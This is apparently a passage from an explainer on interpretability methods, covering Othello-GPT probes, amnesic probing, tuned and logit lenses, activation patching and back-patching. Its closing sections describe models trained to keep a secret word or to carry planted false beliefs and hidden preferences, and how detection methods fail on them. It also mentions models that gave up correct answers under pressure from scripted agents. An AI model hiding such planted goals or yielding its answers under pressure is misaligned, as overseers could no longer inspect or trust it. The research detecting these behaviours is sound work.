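A fairer test of the network would use numbers that were not in its training data. Suppose its loss then rose to 1 bit when predicting from the input but stayed near 0.2 when predicting from the layer 5 state. Memorisation couldn't explain the difference, so the model must have supplied information about which numbers are odd. The network could still have itself combined that information with the instruction, so a single reading can contain both something the model computed and something the network added.

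### The Othello board

Researchers have debated whether Othello-GPT, a transformer that predicts moves in the board game Othello, works out the board position itself or leaves that computation to the reader. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. A new disc flips all opposing discs that it encloses in a line, so a square can change colour many times. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an 8-layer model with 512-dimensional states on 20 million random legal games. Each game was just a list of the squares played, with no board or rules, but the model's top prediction was illegal in only 0.01% of cases.

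Memorised games can't explain this, because Li and colleagues trained another model without any of the games that began with one of the four possible opening moves, and its error rate on the full range of games was 0.02%. They then tested whether the states represent the board, using probes that classify each square as black, white or empty.

Linear probes were wrong about at least 20.4% of squares at every layer, not much better than the 27 to 29% they got on an untrained network. Non-linear probes with one hidden layer were wrong about only 1.7% at the best layer. Li and colleagues concluded that the model represents the board but not in a simple linear form. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the objection that the non-linear probe may have computed the board from the moves. But the non-linear probes were wrong about 26% of squares on the untrained network, which is evidence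 against this objection.

A year later, *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) used the same model and changed only the labels, marking each disc as belonging to the player whose turn it was ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). A linear probe then classified up to 99.6% of squares correctly, compared with about 75% for black and white. Always guessing the most common content of each square at that point in the game gave 61.8%. A linear probe on one state is far too simple to replay a game, so the probe is very unlikely to have computed the board itself.

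The earlier failure has the same cause as the one in the example with the instruction to lie. Let m be 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let p be 1 when it is black's turn and −1 when it is white's. A disc is black when m × p is 1. A linear reader can't compute this product, even if the state represents both m and p. It can still recognise empty squares, which make up about 53% of squares in Li and colleagues' data. If it recognised all of them and guessed the colour of the others, it would be right about 76.5% of the time, close to what the linear black-and-white probes achieved. The probes with a hidden layer could do the multiplication, so they did compute part of the answer, but only the last small step.

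Li and colleagues were right that linear probes couldn't recover the colours they used as labels across all moves, but this didn't mean that the board had no linear representation. If they had trained separate probes for odd and even moves, they would have reached a different conclusion even with the same labels, because "black" always means "mine" on odd moves and "yours" on even ones.

In Othello-GPT, information can also be missing from one position but present at others in the same layer. Before the first attention step, Nanda and colleagues' probe classified squares as empty or occupied with 76.8% accuracy. Immediately after it, accuracy was 98.9%, because attention heads had copied the earlier moves from other positions to the current one.

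The model doesn't always need the complete board to find legal moves. Nanda and colleagues recorded the first layer at which the linear probes got all 64 squares right, and the first at which the unembedding matrix ranked the legal moves above all others. From about the middle of the game, the legal moves were sometimes readable at an earlier layer than the full board, and this became more common towards the end. The researchers suspect that the model has simpler ways to find legal moves when few squares remain empty. An answer can therefore be readable at a layer where an intermediate concept it supposedly depends on is still absent. Editing the board representation still changed the predicted moves late in the game, so the model had not stopped using it.

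Later studies have mostly supported the linear account. According to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), follow-up work found linear board representations even in a model with one layer and one attention head, and these representations were stronger in deeper models. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) extended the experiment to seven types of language model, including Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5, using a method meant to avoid weaknesses of probing, and also concluded that the models learn the board. However, *How GPT learns layer by layer* (2025) compared linear probes with sparse autoencoders on Othello-GPT and found that the probes mainly detect features that help with classification, while the autoencoders gave a better view of how features combine.

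### What a failed search can establish

A trained reader's success is stronger evidence than its failure. If the reader saves 0.5 bits on new texts, the best reader in its class must save at least about as much, so the result is a lower bound on the usable information. If it saves nothing, there may still be usable information, because training may have missed a better reader in the same class. Training can reliably find the best linear reader for a given set of examples, but not the best neural network.

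The reader that does best on the training examples may do poorly on new texts. Xu and colleagues prove an upper bound on the resulting error in the estimate of usable information. The bound grows with the flexibility of the reader class and shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so halving it takes four times as much data. It is loose at ordinary sample sizes. With 10,000 examples and log probabilities of up to 10 nats in size, one of its two terms is 0.78 bits at 95% confidence, which is more than three quarters of a one-bit label. Actual errors are usually much smaller, because the bound has to hold for the worst case.

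The earlier superposition example, with its 4,096 dimensions, gives a more concrete idea of how much data a search needs. There, a reader that knew the direction for "Paris comes next" was wrong about 5.5% of the time. Suppose a researcher instead estimates the direction by subtracting the mean state without the feature from the mean state with it:

| States of each kind used for the estimate | Errors on new states |
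|---|---|
| 20 | 40% |
| 100 | 30% |
| 1,000 | 12% |
| 10,000 | 6% |

With 20 states of each kind, the result would be hard to tell from guessing, even though the feature is present in a form that a linear probe can use. Nanda and colleagues' linear probes took about 100,000 training samples to converge. More flexible probes generally need even more data, so a neural-network probe can miss a feature that a linear probe finds.

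A finding that information is absent also applies only to the class of readers tested. In the modular division experiment by Saurez and colleagues, the model's non-linear output step recovered most of the information that a linear probe missed. A researcher who had tried only the probe could have correctly said that linear readers miss this information, but would have been wrong to call it absent from the model. The same mistake is possible in the middle layers of ordinary transformers.

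A weak probe result is easier to interpret when the researcher knows that the model received the information. In *What do your logits know?*, the linear probes succeeded except at locating the object on a grid of nine squares. The image shows the object's location, so the layer as a whole could still contain it. The probes read the states that led to the first word of the answer, and the location may have been stored at other positions or in a form that is hard to read linearly.

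A useful report of a null result therefore includes the label, the layer and position, the class of readers, the amount of training data and the baseline. For instance, others can test the claim that "linear readers trained on 10,000 states from the last position of layer 5 gained less than 0.05 bits over the input". Researchers can also measure how sensitive their search was by adding a known direction with a strength of 0.5 to half of the recorded states and training the same kind of reader to find it. If the reader misses this planted feature, its failure to find "Paris" is only weak evidence that "Paris" is absent. If it finds the feature easily, the states probably don't contain a "Paris" feature of similar strength along a single direction, although they could still represent "Paris" in another form.

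## How do interventions tell hidden information from unused or absent information?

A probe can recover information that the model never uses. Suppose a state has two entries and the later layers respond only to the first. If the second entry encodes the current word's part of speech, a linear probe can read it perfectly, but changing that entry would not affect the output. Controls with random labels and untrained networks help show that the model put the information there, but not that a later layer uses it.

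To test for use, researchers change a state while the model runs and measure the effect on the output. The most common method is activation patching. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) builds it into a browser tool for people outside the field. In the paper's example, the model completes "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "Rome". In a separate sentence about the Eiffel Tower, the logit lens ranks "France" first and "Paris" third for the layer 20 state at the word "Tower". When this state replaces one in layer 20 of the Colosseum run, the model's answer changes to "Paris".

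The state therefore contains enough to redirect the model in this sentence. If the answer had stayed "Rome", Lincroft and colleagues would infer that the relevant information was elsewhere. But the answer could also stay "Rome" because the remaining layers cannot use what the state contains, or because they recover "Rome" from other positions.

Patching shows whether a model can use a piece of information, while removal shows whether the model needs it. A model can use a feature without needing any one copy of it. For example, if the model stores the feature twice and later layers respond to the stronger copy, removing just one copy changes nothing.

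### Erasing a property

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, erased grammatical properties from BERT's last states and counted how many words the model still predicted correctly. They used linear probes to find the directions to remove. If a probe reads a property along the unit vector w, the component along w disappears with

h' = h − (w · h) w

For h = (2, 1) and w = (0.6, 0.8), the reading w · h is 2. Subtracting 2w from h gives h' = (0.8, −0.6), which has a reading of 0. A new probe can often still find the property along another direction. The procedure therefore trains a new probe, removes the direction it uses, and repeats until new probes do hardly better than always guessing the most common label.

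Removing part of a state can do damage whatever that part represents. As a control, Elazar and colleagues removed the same number of random directions. BERT's states have 768 dimensions, and without any removal the model got 94% of the words right:

| Property | Probe accuracy (most common label) | Directions removed | Words right after erasure | Words right after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
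| Start of a phrase | 85% (59%) | 36 | 94% | 94% |
| End of a phrase | 83% (59%) | 22 | 94% | 94% |
| Named entity | 94% (86%) | 133 | 83% | 93% |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92% (32%) | 264 | 62% | 90% |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 90% (13%) | 585 | 12% | 56% |
| Grammatical relation | 76% (11%) | 738 | 7% | 12% |

A probe can read where phrases start, but BERT's output step doesn't need that information in this test. It seems to need the 12 parts of speech, since erasing them lowers prediction accuracy by 32 points, while removing random directions lowers it by fewer than five. The result for grammatical relations is not very informative, because only 30 dimensions remain after erasure and random removal does nearly as much damage. Across the six properties, probe accuracy was almost uncorrelated with the damage from erasure (0.085), although six values are too few to rule out a moderate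 correlation.

Erasure can also remove features that only accompany the property. To check for this, Elazar and colleagues gave the correct labels back as an extra input and retrained the output step. Accuracy rose to 97% for the 12 parts of speech but only to 74% for grammatical relations, so erasing grammatical relations had removed more than the labels. The check is lenient because the same retraining also improved accuracy on intact states by three or four points.

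In all these tests BERT could see the word it had to predict, so it could mostly copy it. When Elazar and colleagues masked the word, accuracy without erasure was 57 to 58%. Erasing information about where phrases end now lowered accuracy by 1.5 points, compared with 0.4 for erasing random directions. So information that the model doesn't need for one task can matter for another, even with the same layers. Erasing information about the 12 parts of speech lowered accuracy most on short function words. Accuracy fell from 78% to 4% on conjunctions, but only from 43% to 34% on nouns. In one sentence, BERT predicted "rotate" in place of "and".

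Erasing a property from an earlier layer is harder to interpret because later layers can restore it. In tests with unmasked words, Elazar and colleagues erased parts of speech from each of the first seven layers in turn, and probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points. The procedure removes only what linear probes can find and leaves BERT's special marker tokens unchanged, so later layers had other sources of the information. Erasing a property may therefore have little effect on the output even if the model uses it.

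When words were masked, erasing part-of-speech information did the most damage around layer 3 and at layer 12, but probes could read that information accurately only towards the end of the network. The layer where a property is easiest to read is therefore a poor guide to where the model uses it.

The altered states may also be unlike any the model normally produces. Suppose a feature always has a strength of 1 or −1. Erasure sets it to 0, a value that later layers don't normally receive and may handle badly. Erasing random directions controls for this only partly, because most of them probably carry no feature with such sharply separated values.

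### Does the tuned lens depend on the same directions as the model?

Amnesic probing starts from a property that the researcher has chosen. Belrose and colleagues started from the tuned lens and asked which directions its predictions depend on. They define the influence of a direction v on a function f, such as the lens, as

σ(v; f) = average of KL(f(h) ‖ f(h without v))

Here "h without v" means h with its component along v replaced by that component's average over many texts, which is usually less unnatural than zero. An optimiser searches for the direction with the greatest influence on the lens, then for the most influential direction perpendicular to the first, and so on. Belrose and colleagues then removed each direction from the model's own states at every position and measured how much the model's output changed.

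At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, a direction's influence on the lens and its influence on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89. No direction had a large effect on the lens and a small one on the model. The reverse was less consistent, since even directions with almost no effect on the lens changed the model's output by at least 0.002 bits. That makes sense, because attention heads can also carry information from a state to later positions, which the lens doesn't measure.

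This result bears on the worry that a fitted map supplies its own predictions, because a lens that gave the same answer for every state would have no influential directions. However, variance could account for some of the correlation. Replacing a component with its average changes the state most along the directions that vary most, so those directions would tend to have large effects on both the lens and the model even if the two used them differently.

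A second test addresses this by comparing which tokens gain and lose probability. Belrose and colleagues took the ten most influential directions and replaced a state's components along them with those from another text. They computed how this changed the log probability of every token in both the lens and the model. The cosine between the two lists of changes, weighted towards tokens to which the model assigned high probability, measures how well they agree.

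In Pythia 160M, this agreement was somewhat higher for the tuned lens than for the logit lens at every layer. Shared variance alone would not produce the agreement, because a large change can still raise the probability of the wrong tokens. But the agreement rose with depth, so it was weaker in early layers, where the lens's predictions are most in doubt.

### Dormant pathways

Replacing only some components of a state can create a combination that neither prompt produces. For example, a state might have two entries, a and b, where the later layers ignore a but would change the answer if b rose to 1. The state is (1, 0) in the source prompt and (−1, 0) in the target prompt. Replacing the whole target state with the source state has no effect, because b is 0 in both.

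Now suppose a researcher replaces only the component along the diagonal, v = (1, 1)/√2. That component is 1/√2 in the source and −1/√2 in the target, so the patch adds √2 times v, which is (1, 1). The target state becomes (0, 1) and the answer changes. The patch has turned a difference in a, which the model ignores, into a value of b that neither prompt would have produced. The researcher could wrongly conclude that the diagonal holds the information that distinguishes the prompts and determines the answer.

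In 2023, Makelov and colleagues called this an interpretability illusion and argued that it arises in real language models when researchers search for the subspace whose replacement has the desired effect. Wu and colleagues replied that, by this definition, some intuitively correct explanations are illusions too. They attributed the cases found in practice to how the subspaces were trained and evaluated.

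No one disputes the arithmetic, which suggests also replacing the entire state as a check. If replacing the entire state has no effect but replacing one direction does, the one-direction patch has probably activated a dormant pathway. The check can't rule this out in every case, because a state may contain both information the model uses and a dormant pathway. Directions taken from derivatives, like those of the Jacobian lens, should be less prone to the problem. In the example, a has no effect on the output, so the derivative would give it no weight.

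### Moving a state into another prompt

Researchers can also copy a whole state into a run on an unrelated prompt. The new run has no other access to the source text, so any information specific to that text must come from the copied state.

In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) used this method to test whether one state predicts tokens beyond the next one. After "Madison Square Garden is located in", GPT-J-6B continues with "New York City". They moved the state at "in" to the same layer at the last token of another prompt, such as "Hello! Could you please tell me more about". If the second run produces "New York City", the state at "in" must have contained information about those words.

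After four handwritten prompts gave poor results, Pal and colleagues fitted a ten-vector prompt for each layer, leaving GPT-J unchanged. With these prompts, accuracy on the token after the next one exceeded 48% at the best layer, compared with 20.1% for a table of common word pairs. The handwritten prompts had failed on the same kind of state, so their failure didn't show that the information was absent, as Pal and colleagues also conclude.

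The 48% probably overstates what the state contributes. When the receiving run has to produce "York", its input already includes "New". GPT-J predicts continuations far better than a table of word pairs does, so it would often produce "York" without the state. A stricter baseline would keep "New" and insert the state from a different text. The researchers also tested only positions where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, which are probably easier than average.

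Linear maps, which received only the state and not "New", did much worse. When the state came from a lowercase word preceded by a space, they were right 21 to 26% of the time at layer 14, compared with 52% for the fitted prompt. The extra token may explain some of that gap.

Accuracy on later tokens peaked in the middle layers, while accuracy on the next token peaked at the last layer. Accuracy on later tokens may decline after the middle layers because late states contain less information about those tokens. But a state inserted at a late layer also has few layers left to process it in the receiving run, and that alone could produce the decline.

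### What the receiving run adds

*Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) generalizes transplants by letting the researcher choose the receiving prompt, position and layer, and even a different receiving model. The logit lens is the special case in which the state goes straight to the last layer.

One method reads the next-token prediction from a hidden state by using a prompt that shows several tokens, each followed by an arrow and the same token again. The state replaces the final token in this list, and the pattern encourages the model to repeat whatever the state represents. In all four models tested, this method matched the model's own top token more often from layer 10 onwards than the logit lens or a fitted affine map did. In the first ten layers, it did no better than the logit lens and slightly worse than the fitted map.

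Ghandeharioun and colleagues fitted what they call a tuned lens by least squares to reproduce the last state, whereas the original tuned lens was fitted to match the output distribution. Their map therefore has the same weakness as the linear shortcuts between layers, and the comparison may underrate the original.

In another experiment, they took GPT-J's state at the last token of a name such as "United States" and inserted it in place of the x in a prompt such as "The largest city in x". They compared the model's answers with those of logistic regression probes on 12 kinds of facts. Inserting the state did significantly better than the probes on six kinds and significantly worse on one. For the CEO of a company, it was 48% accurate and the probes were 5% accurate.

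The state may contain nothing about the CEO, though. If it identifies the company, the receiving run can retrieve the CEO as it would from the company's name. Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge that the computation after the transplant can add information, and claim only that the information can be decoded with the help of that computation. Their results fit this explanation, since transplants did best relative to the probes when the states came from early layers, where the source run had had few layers in which to retrieve anything.

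The scoring also favoured the transplants. A transplant counted as correct if the answer appeared within 20 generated tokens for any choice of receiving layer, while a probe made one prediction. Half of the tasks had fewer than 40 examples, and a probe can't predict a CEO who never appears in its training data.

Transplanting a state into another prompt is more informative about what the state contains from earlier words. Ghandeharioun and colleagues took Vicuna 13B's states at the last token of "Diana, Princess of Wales" and inserted them into a prompt that asks for a description. States from the first two layers produced "Country in the United Kingdom". The layer 5 state produced a description of the title held by the wife of the Prince of Wales, and the layer 6 state produced a description of Diana herself. "Wales" alone is unlikely to produce a description of that title, so by layer 5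 the state almost certainly contained information from earlier words. It is less certain that the layer 6 state identified Diana, because the second prompt could have led the model to produce the most famous holder of the title.

Across 400 names, the descriptions grew more accurate up to about layer 5 and then slowly got worse. The decline doesn't necessarily mean that the states lost information. When researchers insert a state at layer 10, the earlier layers still contain the placeholder "x", and later tokens can attend to it. Ghandeharioun and colleagues think this may have contaminated the descriptions.

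### Giving the model a second chance

A model may represent a fact and still fail to use it because the fact becomes available too late. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) studied questions such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". The model has to get from "Imagine" to John Lennon, the intermediate concept, and then to Yoko Ono. They removed questions that a model could answer without "Imagine" or without "the performer of", since those don't require both steps. They then examined cases where six Llama and Pythia models knew both facts separately but got the combined question wrong.

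Using transplants, Biran and colleagues could usually find the intermediate concept at the last token of "Imagine" in the early layers. In Llama 3 8B, they found it in 46% of cases whether the final answer was right or wrong, but it first appeared at layer 8.9 on average for right answers and layer 11.9 for wrong ones. This delay suggests that the model sometimes answers wrongly because it finds "Lennon" only after the layers that can recall his spouse have run.

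They tested this with a method called back-patching. They recorded a state at a later layer, ran the same question again, and inserted the state at the same position in an earlier layer, so the information passed through some of the layers a second time. This produced the correct answer for 32 to 66% of the questions the models had got wrong, depending on the model and the position.

In these figures, a question counts as corrected if any pair of layers works. A model with 32 layers has 496 pairs. If each pair had an independent 0.1% chance of producing the right answer, 39% of questions would have at least one success. Pairs aren't independent, and a random disturbance would seldom produce a particular name, but it could help where the right answer was already a close second. Inserting states from other questions would show how often that happens. Under the same counting rule, it is also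 unsurprising that every question answered correctly at first stayed correct for at least one pair.

Where back-patching succeeds is stronger evidence than how often it succeeds. In Llama 2 13B, back-patching at "Imagine" worked best with states from the lower layers, where the model identifies the performer, and never worked when the states were inserted in high layers. At the last position, it worked best when it moved states from upper layers to low ones. This pattern would be expected if the model had run out of suitable layers. But a second pass gives the model more computation of every kind, so the experiment doesn't show that the later layers lacked the fact itself. Biran and colleagues also point out that the method can't yet be used to answer questions, because nobody knows in advance which pair of layers will work.

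A successful back-patch also does not show whether the original state contained "Yoko Ono", because the second pass may have computed it from "Lennon". Back-patches from the last position produced the right answer to 33 to 65% of the questions that the models got wrong. In those cases, the original state may have contained the answer without the model using it, or the second pass may have computed it.

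Ghandeharioun and colleagues had reported a similar result for Vicuna 13B. They moved the state at the end of "the company that created Visual Basic Script" into the place where a company name would follow "The current CEO of". Accuracy rose from 20% to 50%, again counting success with any pair of layers. However, the test had only 46 questions, and the researchers marked where each step began.

### Adding a concept that the model already represents

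In 2026, Ni and Zou tested whether models that had given in to three scripted agents could still use the concept behind their original answer. They added the concept's Jacobian lens direction at the last position, one layer at a time, at strengths from 10 to 80% of the state's length. As a control, they added the direction of the original answer itself, which restored that answer in 66 to 98% of cases, so the models responded to such changes.

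Adding the intermediate concept at 20% strength restored the original answer in 41% of cases in Qwen3.5-4B and 19% in Qwen3.6-27B. Adding an unrelated concept restored it in 8% and 9%, respectively. In Gemma, the intermediate concept did no better than the unrelated one (at most 4%), and in Llama it had no effect. Yet the concept was about as readable with the lens in Gemma as in Qwen3.6-27B.

The Qwen results show that the second step still worked once the concept was strong enough, but not that the weaker trace already in the state affected anything, since these models were giving the wrong answer. For Gemma, Ni and Zou caution that a push along one direction at one position may not capture how the model uses the concept.

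The results also depended on the strength of the intervention. Ni and Zou chose 20% after seeing the results, and for the larger Qwen model the uncertainty ranges for the original and unrelated concepts touch. At higher strengths, the effect of the concept vanished, while random directions restored the answer more often, probably because the changes were disrupting the models in ways unrelated to the concept.

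### Models with planted secrets

Most of these experiments are hard to interpret because nobody knows what the state contains. Ni and Zou tried to solve this by having a coordinator tell the model which letter to give in a multiple-choice test, regardless of which it would have given on its own. A reader fixed in advance ranked the model's own letter first in none of 1,000 cases. They concluded that the reader couldn't detect a difference they knew existed, and stopped reading letters. But as with the intermediate concepts, a model told what to say may not have computed its own answer.

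Training a model to keep a secret gives researchers more control. Cywiński and colleagues (2025) trained Taboo models, which give clues about a secret word. Later work recovered the words with activation oracles, language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Even here the ground truth is incomplete, because a model could have learned clues during training and repeat them without representing the word. Researchers could test this by replacing the word's direction with another word's and checking whether the clues change.

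In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) examined whether success on such models predicts success elsewhere. They trained 61 small models, based on OLMo2-1B and Gemma 3 1B, to believe false facts about baking cakes, to favour Italian food or to bring up submarines when discussing the military. They used seven training methods for each behaviour. Some trained the finished model on example conversations, documents describing the behaviour, or pairs of better and worse answers, with or without unrelated data. One built the behaviour into an earlier stage of the model's ordinary training.

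Strong behaviours are easier to detect than weak ones, so they adjusted the training until models with the same behaviour showed it about equally often. They then tried activation oracles, the logit lens, the Jacobian lens and a steering method. For steering, they added the average difference between the trained and original models' states and examined the resulting text. For the two lenses, they used the same kind of difference and measured how much probability went to words related to the behaviour.

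How well each reading method worked depended strongly on how the researchers had trained the model. Models that learned the behaviour during ordinary training were often harder to read than models that were taught it afterwards. Models that learned it by imitating another model were usually harder still. Otherwise, the ranking of the training methods changed with the behaviour, the model and the reading method. So a lens can reveal a planted preference in one model but fail on another that acts on the same preference just as often.

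That failure doesn't show that the information was hidden in the states. The researchers gave the oracles activations from prompts unrelated to the behaviour, and the lenses read averages over general conversations. A model can store a tendency to mention submarines in its weights and represent submarines only when someone brings up the military. On a prompt about gardening, the state could lack this information even though the model has the tendency. To tell hidden information from absent information, one would read the states in conversations that trigger the behaviour, just before the model mentions a submarine, and then erase what the oracle or lens finds.
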